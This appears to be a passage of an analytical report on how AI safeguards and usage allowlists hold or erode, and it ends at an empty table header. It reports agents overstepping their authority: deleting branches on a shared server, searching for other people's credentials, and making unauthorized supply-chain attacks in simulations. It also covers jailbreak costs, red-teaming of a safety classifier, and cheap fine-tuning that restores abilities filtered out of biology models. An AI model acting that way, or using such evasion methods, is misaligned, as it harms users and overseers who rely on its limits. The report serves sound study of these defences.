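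By the summer of 2026, the cost of jailbreaking a leading model varied widely between developers. The research group FAR.AI estimated this cost for four models, counting only jailbreaks reliable enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker could get past the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, and $24 was enough in the area where Grok was weakest. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

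A cost of $14,000 to find a jailbreak would deter a curious teenager, but not a ransomware gang that expects to collect $500,000 from one victim. If the first person to find it publishes it, everyone else can use it for almost nothing until the provider blocks it.

Providers do block known jailbreaks, which improves results in tests that reuse old ones. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security group 0DIN had 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The drop is large, although 0DIN called the 11 a minimum because the June shutdown of Fable 5 cut its testing short. 0DIN also has an interest in making the problem look urgent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a similar improvement in the model itself. Before OpenAI added its outer layers of filters, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber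 jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hours of expert labor may soon be a poor measure of a safeguard's strength, because attackers can automate the work. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks overnight, seven hours of expert work is no longer much of an obstacle. The cost of computing then matters more, and so does the chance of getting caught, since a provider that monitors its accounts can ban an attacker halfway through the search.

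### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent is a program in which a model acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. It can act outside its scope even if nobody tries to trick it.

Anthropic calls an agent overeager when it understands the user's goal but takes steps toward it that the user never authorized. The company keeps a log of such incidents involving its own staff, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its programming agent, describes several. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server. Another agent ran into a login error and began searching the computer for credentials belonging to other people or tasks.

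The model itself causes these breaches, without any customer pressure, jailbreak, rival or fine-tuning. They are hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving until one crosses a limit the user had in mind but may never have written down.

How often agents go beyond their task depends heavily on the test. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, while Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and on September 28 AISI published simulations in which Astra made unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier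 OpenAI models had.

Both results can be true, because a model may learn to respect the boundary in one kind of task and still overstep in another that its developer didn't think to include. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a similar warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. An outside test that contradicts the developer's is especially valuable when the developer's own test shows a score of 0%, since that leaves the developer with no failures to study.

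### How a permission list grows

Users can also expand an agent's scope. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. A user could approve the request once or create a rule that allowed similar commands in future. These rules form an allowlist that the user controls and can add to at the moment when a refusal would be most annoying.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a sales report shows the wrong total. The agent asks to run a short Python script to add up one column. The developer approves, sees twelve more requests like it that morning, and creates a rule that allows all Python commands. It feels like a small decision, but Python is a general-purpose programming language, so the rule permits almost anything a computer can do. A month later, the same rule lets the agent delete a folder or send a customer file to an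 outside server without asking.

Many users give coding agents broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands by June 2026, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules with the same effect, such as one allowing all Python commands. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, but even in the second case, about a quarter of active users had let the agent do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission checks off.

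People rarely reject the individual requests either. Users approved 93% of them according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to its August article. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests are safe and a careful person would approve them too. Better evidence of carelessness is that the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They seem to pay much more attention when deciding what the agent should do next than when deciding whether it may run another command after dozens that day.

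*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's copy of an Anthropic study, reports that people gradually let Claude Code work without manual approval more often the longer they have had an account. Some of this increase may reflect setup rather than growing trust, because new users start with the cautious default and take time to find the settings they prefer.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, so they have partly moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise code edits, which the user can undo, but it works badly when an agent deletes a database, because the user notices the problem only after the damage.

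By the definitions used for other allowlists, the agent that hunts for credentials commits a breach, while the developer who permits all Python commands formally widens the list under customer demand. The two problems need different remedies, because a better-behaved model reduces breaches but may lead to more widening by giving people more reason to trust it.

The second problem can also hide the first. Once the developer's rule allows every Python command, an agent that uses Python to delete a folder breaks no rule. A company that counts violations will see fewer after the list widens, even though the agent is behaving as before. Anyone who wants to know whether agents are improving therefore has to check whether the permissions stayed the same.

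### Replacing the user's approval

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous requests. It had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the request on the screen changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

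That decline is close to what Rasmussen's theory of drift predicts for any reviewer who sees a long run of harmless cases, and it happened within a single session. The exact figures may not carry over to real work, because the testers were using somebody else's project in a test environment and had nothing to lose. They may have clicked through more readily than an engineer looking after a company's live database.

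Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a classifier review the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. On August 14, 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In auto mode, Claude Code also ignores the user's broadest rules, such as one allowing all Python commands. Anthropic thus reversed much of what its customers had done to widen the agent's permissions, at least until they switch to another mode.

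On Anthropic's figures, auto mode stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as manual approval, which goes against the usual argument for allowlists. Under manual approval, any action not on the list has to wait for the user. Auto mode works more like a blocklist, because an action goes ahead unless the classifier blocks it. Refusal by default is safer in principle, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, but it gives little protection if the user approves nearly every exception. It would therefore be odd to call the change to auto mode erosion.

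In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. That is only about nine cases, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. Volokh described courts and legislatures making the same mistake when they remember a precedent but forget its limits.

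Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It has a commercial interest in these results, since it says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

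### What tests and usage records leave out

OffTopicEval tested models with only a system prompt. A real bank may also add a filter that blocks messages about anything but banking, cap the length of conversations, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. Its assistant could then do much better than the same model did in the test. It could also do worse, because real users can keep trying for weeks and tell each other what works, and because the bank keeps changing the instructions, the tools and the model.

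Tests also contain far more off-topic questions than a bank would see. Suppose the bank's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, and 100 of them include an off-topic request, of which 5 are disguised. At OffTopicEval's average failure rates, the assistant would answer about 28 of the 95 plain requests and 4 of the 5 disguised ones. That is 32 conversations out of 10,000, which most banks could tolerate. A company guarding a dangerous capability cannot rely on a low total, because the few people who disguise their requests are the ones it most needs to refuse.

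Usage records capture real work, but they rarely show what the right decision would have been. A 97% approval rate, for example, does not show how many of the approved commands were dangerous. Comparisons between groups of users are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, and people who insist on approving each step may be working on the riskiest systems. The sample was also limited to flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

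Companies could get better evidence by planting tests in their own products. A bank could send its live assistant a few hundred disguised questions a month, from accounts that look like customers', and count how many it answers. A software company could occasionally show its engineers a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic's study did with hired testers. The company would know the right answer to each test, and its engineers would be working on systems they cared about.

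## Experiments: how cheaply fine-tuning restores what was left out

Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, a developer who wants to restrict one needs a limit that survives further training.

In biology, the usual choice is to keep some data out of the original training. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants). The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Both exclusions made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

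The filter is a blocklist, because it keeps any data it doesn't exclude. But the finished model works more as if it had an allowlist of subjects, since it tends to be poor at those missing from its training data. This limit doesn't depend on vetting users or scanning their requests, so it could in principle hold even on a computer the developer doesn't control.

Older methods suppress an ability after the model has acquired it, either by training the model to refuse or by "unlearning," which is further training meant to disrupt particular knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) noted that a few steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights, could undo both. It presented a method designed to withstand hundreds of steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that later tests found this method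 struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's other abilities. Work on both attacks and defenses has continued in 2026, with *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), respectively.

### Protein models with and without viruses

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured what filtering removes and what it takes to restore it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters in these strings, much as a text model learns from sentences.

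The researchers trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on filtered data, so that they could compare each filtered model with a counterpart trained on all the data. The filters were nested. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, the next removed those from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the next removed all viral proteins. The widest also removed similar proteins from other organisms, but still excluded only 4.8% of the entries.

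The three tests were filling in hidden letters, ranking mutations by their effect on a protein, and predicting which distant parts of the chain touch when it folds. Filtering made the larger models worse at all three on viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact. A score of 1 on the mutation test means the model's ranking matches the laboratory's perfectly, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Filtering out all viral proteins lowered the largest model's mutation score on viruses by 0.124, but its folding score fell by only 2.8 percentage points.

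The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on viral mutations grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on these mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On non-viral mutations, both versions gained about 0.23. A developer who filters a larger model therefore loses little of the benefit of its size outside the excluded subject.

However, most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one the unfiltered models had handled best. Retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened the largest model's mutation predictions.

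### What it cost to put the viruses back

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their training data. At every model size, performance returned to the level of the unfiltered models, or close to it. Fine-tuning used less than half a percent as much data as the original training.

The most expensive case was restoring the largest model's ability to fill in hidden letters, which took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. (An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The figure is a range because the researchers tested the model only at intervals.) They assumed that an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, would run at 34% of its maximum speed, which comes to about 1.2 exaFLOPs an hour:

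14 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 12 hours, and 24 ÷ 1.2 = 20 hours

At $4 an hour, that is $47 to $79, using the unrounded hours. The next table converts their other results at the same rate.

| Model size (parameters) | Cost to restore filling in hidden letters | Cost to restore mutation predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
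| 650 million | About $14 to $15 | About $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | About $16 to $23 |

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, but it's hard to say how much larger. When model size increased about fourfold, from 150 million to 650 million parameters, the cost of restoring the first ability rose at least ninefold. When size increased nearly fivefold again, to 3 billion, the cost rose only three- to sixfold. Restoring a 300-billion-parameter model would cost $4,700 to $7,900 if cost grew in proportion to size, or about $470,000 to $790,000 if it grew with the square of size. The researchers trained each model only once, so they don't have enough data to tell which estimate is closer. In any case, most specialized biology models are far smaller than 300 billion parameters.

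Fine-tuning on permitted data can also undo part of a filter. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, it closed 63% of the gap in viral mutation predictions, though only 33% on a separate set of tests. A laboratory that adapts a filtered model for innocent work might therefore weaken the filter unintentionally.

### Evo 2

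A year earlier, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested a filter on a model already in public use. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on some viruses and checked whether it also improved on others they had held back.

Fine-tuning also worked for held-back viruses if they were close relatives of those used in the fine-tuning. After 0.72 hours on an H100, or about $3 at the same price, Evo 2 predicted the sequences of a held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences of a kind it had originally trained on. When a whole genus, the next larger grouping, was held back, a much longer run brought a modest improvement in one case and no significant improvement in the other. A filter that leaves out one species but keeps its relatives would therefore give very little protection,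 but a wider exclusion gives more if the missing data is hard to get.

Restoring mutation prediction took longer. After 28.9 hours of fine-tuning, which cost about $116, Evo 2's score rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. Wei and colleagues got a similar score without fine-tuning by reading Evo 2's internal signals instead of its ordinary output, which suggests that some relevant information had survived the filter.

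An unfiltered Evo 2 would have been a better comparison than ESM-2, which differs from Evo 2 in much more than its training data. A score of 0.164 is also low. Wei and colleagues call the improved correlation modest and say that the model's abilities are "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes."

### Language models

Filtering has looked stronger in language models. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about dual-use biology. Their strictest filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, removing between 8% and 9% of all documents. The resulting models knew much less about the subject but did no worse on unrelated tests.

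They then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

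Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack costs about $50. They assume that 10,000 fine-tuning steps are enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues say their models could resist that many. Even if full recovery took ten times as many steps, the attack would cost only about $500. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more.

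Data may cost more than computing. For their attack, O'Brien and colleagues used a collection from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and test questions. They think a comparable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars. An attacker would also need much more expertise to assemble truly dangerous material than to rent a chip for a day.

Filtering training data also can't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on the test. This is of limited use to an attacker, who could simply read the passage. A safeguard that disrupts how the model processes harmful topics blocked this method, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Replacing the missing text with deliberately false biology also failed, and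 often increased the models' knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Restoring the medical ability by fine-tuning took 13 times as much medical text as it did after a leading unlearning method. When they filtered whole documents, it took only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning.

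They also found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rose with model size on the hidden-letter test. Nobody has yet shown which pattern holds for models as large as those leading companies sell.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

With hosted fine-tuning, the provider keeps the weights but lets customers train a version of the model on their own data. For example, a law firm might upload 2,000 of its contracts and then use the customized model through the API.

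Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that it could compromise safety training even when users didn't intend it to. Providers can check the data that customers upload, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues found such defenses ineffective in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, because harmless-looking data could get past OpenAI's detection. Their result dates from February 2025, so it doesn't show how well a provider's checks work now.

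But the customized model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can still filter its answers or delete it. The $50 cost of attacking downloaded weights therefore isn't a fair estimate of the cost of misusing a hosted model.

Keeping the weights private also makes filtering the training data more useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. Other researchers have tried to confine such knowledge to a small part of the model, which the developer could remove from the public version and keep in the version for vetted users. With either design, a jailbreak would expose less dual-use knowledge than it would with the present pairs of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which differ mainly in their refusals and filters.

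### From a restored score to erosion

In the terms used for allowlists, retraining a filtered model to work on an excluded subject is a breach. The experiments show that this can take less than a day on one chip, but researchers did it on purpose, so the results don't show how often anyone else does it or give a rate of erosion. A breach could happen in the week of a model's release or never, depending on who wants the result.

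A restored score also falls well short of demonstrating harm. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well models handle viral proteins in general, and they say no benchmark yet links such scores to biological risk for this kind of model. Even their unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model scored only about 0.26 on viral mutations in one set of tests. Someone who restored this ability would still have a weak one, and would need to do difficult laboratory work to make anything with it.

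The cost estimates exclude finding and preparing the data. This omission matters little for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but it could matter a great deal for language models, as the $200,000 project suggests. The estimates also don't account for the skill required, although AI may be making that less of an obstacle. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. AISI expects the agents to get better at this.

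Other limitations point the opposite way. Maiwald and colleagues tried only simple fine-tuning, and cheaper attacks may exist. In some cases an attacker doesn't need to breach the filter. Wei and colleagues spent 28.9 hours bringing Evo 2 close to the performance of ESM-2, which anyone could already download. The availability of ESM-2 as a replacement had already removed much of the value of Evo 2's filter for that task.

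Filtering alone therefore seems too weak to enforce an allowlist of subjects on a small, downloadable biology model. It still withholds the ability from people who use the model without modifying it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers or governments may also need to control access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them.

### Controlling the data

Controls on models include the vetted access that Anthropic and OpenAI offer biologists. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controls on data, with five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what a model might learn from each kind of data.

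| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, including the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and limits on downloads |
| 2 | Traits, such as host range, of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Only for people with accredited identities |
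| 3 | Traits, such as transmissibility, of viruses likely to infect humans | Only for approved uses |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Only after prior screening |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. Some health researchers already use patient records this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also block the export of any model trained on it, since someone with the weights could use the ability without having the data.

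The rules would cover only newly created data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that withdrawing data that is already public would probably be futile, but that most of the data for future biology models doesn't exist yet. The levels therefore wouldn't stop someone from repeating Maiwald and colleagues' fine-tuning with today's public proteins.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. Developers now mostly decide for themselves what to leave out. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that no expert-backed guidance existed on which data poses meaningful risks (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

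The proposal works only if dangerous abilities require particular data. Maiwald and colleagues offer some support, because their filters mostly affected the viral families they removed. Maiwald and another author worked on both papers, so this evidence is not fully independent of the proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences how well viruses will thrive, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If that approach keeps improving, they would have to redraw the levels.

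Scientists also have career reasons to resist restricting access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, points out that promotion committees reward open code and open weights, and that most wouldn't count a managed release as a comparable contribution. A laboratory that restricts its data or model would also have to pay for years to run the service that provides access.

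Bloomfield and colleagues want officials to lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, so that researchers can share data quickly. If the Board defined "significant outbreak" beforehand, this widening of access would be planned. But researchers anywhere could then download the data, and officials would have no way to restrict those copies when the outbreak ended.

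## Comparison cases: lists that held, and lists backed by law

As with face search, reporters mostly notice the allowlists that fail or look likely to, so a count of known cases can badly overstate how often allowlists fail. Suppose companies run 1,000 allowlists and 500 of them erode within two years. If journalists and researchers describe 40% of the lists that erode and 2% of those that hold, they will describe 200 failures and 10 successes, and 95% of the known cases will be failures. If only 100 lists erode and 900 hold, they will describe 40 failures and 18 successes at the same rates, and 69% of the known cases will still be failures.

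It therefore helps to look at lists that nobody complained about, and at lists that had the force of law.

### Google's celebrity recognition service

In October 2019 Google began selling a service that finds well-known actors and athletes in photos and film. A studio could use it to find every scene with a particular actor without paying someone to watch the archive. This was a narrow exception, because Google Cloud had decided in 2018 not to sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the policy questions, according to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud unveils facial ‘Celebrity Recognition’ API that follows AI Principles*.

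Google restricted who could use its celebrity recognition service, what they could use it for and whom it could identify. According to *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019), a customer had to pass a manual review as an established media company or partner, and could search only professionally produced content. Google supplied the gallery of several thousand faces, and customers could not add anyone to it, "even for private use." Google Cloud's application form tied each approval to a single project, so a broadcaster's news department could not use the access granted to its film archive.

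Many of these limits came from a human rights assessment that Google commissioned before the launch from BSR, a nonprofit that works with companies. Google paid for it, and BSR kept editorial control. *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) recommended vetting customers, defining "celebrity" narrowly and letting celebrities opt out, and Google planned to do all three. One of BSR's concerns was that police might ask media companies to reveal where a politically active celebrity had been.

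No dated text shows Google loosening these limits. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* record no widening of the service between its launch and December 2024. Its documentation, still online in August 2026, kept the limits on customers and content. By then the service was no longer running, because Google Cloud had announced its retirement in September 2024 and scheduled its shutdown for September 16, 2025. The list lasted for the service's entire life of five years and ten months.

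This is good evidence that Google did not formally widen the limits, but much weaker evidence that customers did not breach them. BSR noted that Google had little insight into how customers used the service, so an approved broadcaster could have run it on security camera footage without Google knowing. Google could also have added more kinds of people to the celebrity gallery without changing its rules. Its terms, as quoted by VentureBeat, covered people "whose primary profession involves voluntarily being the subject of public media attention," which could include a talk show host or perhaps a politician.

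### Why Google's list held

The fixed gallery probably helps explain why the list held. A customer who broke the rules could still identify only celebrities, and Google built the gallery from licensed images, so adding each new face took some work. Clearview AI, by contrast, already had billions of faces when ICE found new uses for them.

Google may also have had little money at stake. It did not publish sales figures, but companies rarely retire products that earn a lot. If few customers wanted the service, Google would have faced little pressure to extend it.

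Legal risk may have mattered too. The Illinois law that cost Facebook $650 million made it expensive to collect ordinary people's faceprints without consent. A gallery of people who had sought publicity and could opt out was presumably safer than one that customers could fill with their employees or neighbors. This explanation fits the design, though BSR and Google cited human rights rather than lawsuits.

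The list may also have held because anyone Google refused could go to Amazon. When Google launched its service, VentureBeat reported that Amazon offered celebrity recognition without reviewing customers and that Microsoft's version, which Microsoft said covered a million celebrities, was generally available. Amazon still offered celebrity recognition through ordinary sign-up in July 2026, along with searches for other faces, according to the *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*. BSR had warned that other providers might step in. Refused customers had no need to argue with Google, so the list was easy to keep, but it kept the capability from almost nobody.

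Google's restraint over general face search had a similar result. *'Too dangerous'* (Allyn, 2023) reports Eric Schmidt's 2011 statement that Google had built the technology and held it back. PimEyes and Clearview AI later sold face search tools of their own.

Of these explanations, the fixed gallery is the only one that another provider could easily copy. Anthropic does something similar with Claude Security, whose customers are told about flaws and given fixes but cannot prompt Mythos. A restricted hacking model differs from Google's service in the other respects, since many customers want one and will pay a lot for it.

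### Microsoft's Limited Access rules

On June 21, 2022, Microsoft moved face recognition in its Azure cloud service from open access to an allowlist by requiring new customers to apply before they could use it. Microsoft put celebrity recognition under the same rule (*Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*, 2022). Existing customers had until June 30, 2023 to get approval or lose access. Microsoft also withdrew tools meant to infer people's emotions, gender or age from their faces.

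The list of approved uses has changed little. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Expands on AI Face Standardization Rules and Guidelines* (2022) named four commercial uses: verifying identity, opening doors without a card, personalizing shared devices and keeping out blocked users. By June 2026 Microsoft's *Transparency Note* also listed searching media archives and checking that a live person is in front of the camera. The live-person check can't identify anyone, and the media use may not be new, since the 2022 summary was short and Microsoft must have expected media customers when it required an application for celebrity recognition.

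If anything, the conditions for users seem to have become stricter. By July 2025 Microsoft was accepting only customers who worked directly with its account teams, and only for the use they chose when they registered. It could also ask them to prove their eligibility again.

Microsoft separately refuses to sell face recognition to US police. Its president, Brad Smith, announced the ban in June 2020 (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Microsoft's stated condition for lifting it is strong regulation grounded in human rights. This resembles a plan for widening the allowlist, though Microsoft would decide which law was strong enough. The ban was still in place six years later.

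The ban has a gap for federal agencies. ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* revealed that Microsoft had pitched the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration, and noted that the company had not confirmed whether its new pledge covered federal agencies. The Transparency Note specifies "state or local police," so a federal agency could apparently still apply for an approved government use, such as identifying someone in an emergency.

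Microsoft's rules for a related product, its Azure OpenAI service, may have loosened slightly. In 2024 Microsoft barred US police from using the service for face recognition. But Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that an earlier version of the terms had forbidden all customers to identify faces with it, so the change may have given police in other countries more ways to use the service.

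### Amazon's halt on police use

Amazon's restriction was a blocklist with one entry, the police. On June 10, 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year halt on police use of its face recognition technology. It did not restrict other customers. The Associated Press article *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition* reports that Amazon extended the halt in May 2021 without giving a reason or an end date.

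The halt in Amazon's contract terms was narrower than the one in its announcement. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the terms. A copy from June 24, 2020 did not mention the halt, and one from June 26 restricted it to criminal investigations. Amazon later specified that the halt covered only face comparison, which police could still use to look for missing persons. If the announcement is taken literally, exceptions appeared within 16 days, but Amazon could reply that it had always intended these details.

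The difference became important in January 2024, when the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition, the Amazon service that includes face comparison. The department mentioned finding nudity, weapons and explosives in images, but did not mention faces. Amazon said nothing in the disclosure showed a violation. It did not directly answer when Computer Weekly asked whether the halt covered federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment.

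A former employee also alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold face recognition to UK police. In June 2024 Amazon denied breaching the halt. Biometric Update had not verified the employee's documents when it published *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. According to that article, Amazon's first response to the claim stressed that a self-imposed halt is not a legal obligation.

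### New Orleans: a list written into law

A law should be harder to reinterpret, because the people it restricts can't change it on their own. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020. On July 21, 2022, during a rise in violent crime, the city council voted 4–2 to let police request searches when investigating violent crimes, according to Police Magazine (2022).

Two weeks later the council added safeguards. The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reported that police would have to send the council quarterly figures on their requests, and could not use the technology to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. The original proposal required a judge to approve each request, but the council dropped this after judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them. The police had no face recognition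 software of their own, so they sent each request to a center at the state police headquarters, which gave the city another point of control.

That same year, a private nonprofit called Project NOLA added live face recognition to its camera network. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), an NPR story, reports that about 200 cameras compare the faces of passersby with "hot lists" of roughly 250 people, and a computer voice alerts the staff to a match. Some of the people are wanted by the authorities, while others are listed because Project NOLA's founder, a former police officer named Bryan Lagarde, suspects them of serious crimes.

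Under the ordinance, an officer investigating a violent crime sends a picture of a suspect to the state center to get a name. Project NOLA's live alerts instead tell officers where a person whose name they already have is standing. The ACLU of Louisiana argues that the ordinance did not allow live recognition by an outside group. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 because she thought they might be illegal. A *Washington Post* investigation made the arrangement widely known the next month.

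The pause had limits. Ten men escaped from the city's jail that May, and Kirkpatrick said police used face recognition the same day to identify one of them. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reported that Project NOLA's cameras were part of the manhunt. Lagarde told NPR in December that he still sent the department "unsolicited" tips. He also kept sending matches to state police and federal agencies, which a city ordinance doesn't control.

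According to Agaro's *Project Dystopia* (2025), Kirkpatrick asked the council to loosen the law, and two members proposed an ordinance that would have authorized the live system. *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (Axios, 2025) reports that one of them withdrew it in August 2025. Project NOLA's network was still running a year later, according to *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* (Current Affairs).

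### What legal force adds

The New Orleans ordinance had some effect. Kirkpatrick wanted the alerts but stopped them, apparently without a court order, because she might be breaking the law. She then had to ask publicly for the law to be changed, which the council has so far declined to do. In Denmark, by contrast, parliament eventually rewrote the law to match what police were already doing with DNA.

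The ordinance was much worse at detecting a breach. The live network had been active since 2022, but the department did not pause the alerts until 2025. The quarterly reports probably didn't help, because they covered requests that police sent to the state center, and Project NOLA's alerts arrived without a request. Police got the capability by a different route from the one the council had regulated. Law professor Ryan Calo called the arrangement a "shell game," in which private citizens do the surveillance and the legal duties of the police no longer apply.

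Legal limits also last only as long as the people who can change them want them to. The council reversed its own ban in at most about two and a half years. The US government's June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models was even more abrupt, though it reduced access. A court-approved settlement such as Clearview AI's may be more durable than an ordinance, because the company's opponents can enforce it and a new council majority can't repeal it.

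### The lists side by side

The table covers 23 allowlists, in order of launch. It leaves out Amazon's halt, because that was a blocklist, and Clearview's early claim to serve only law enforcement, because it was never true. "Held" means the owner did not loosen the list and no breach is known. A dash means the list is too new to judge.

| Allowlist | Launch | What it permitted | Enforcement | After 12 months | After 24 months |
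|---|---|---|---|---|---|
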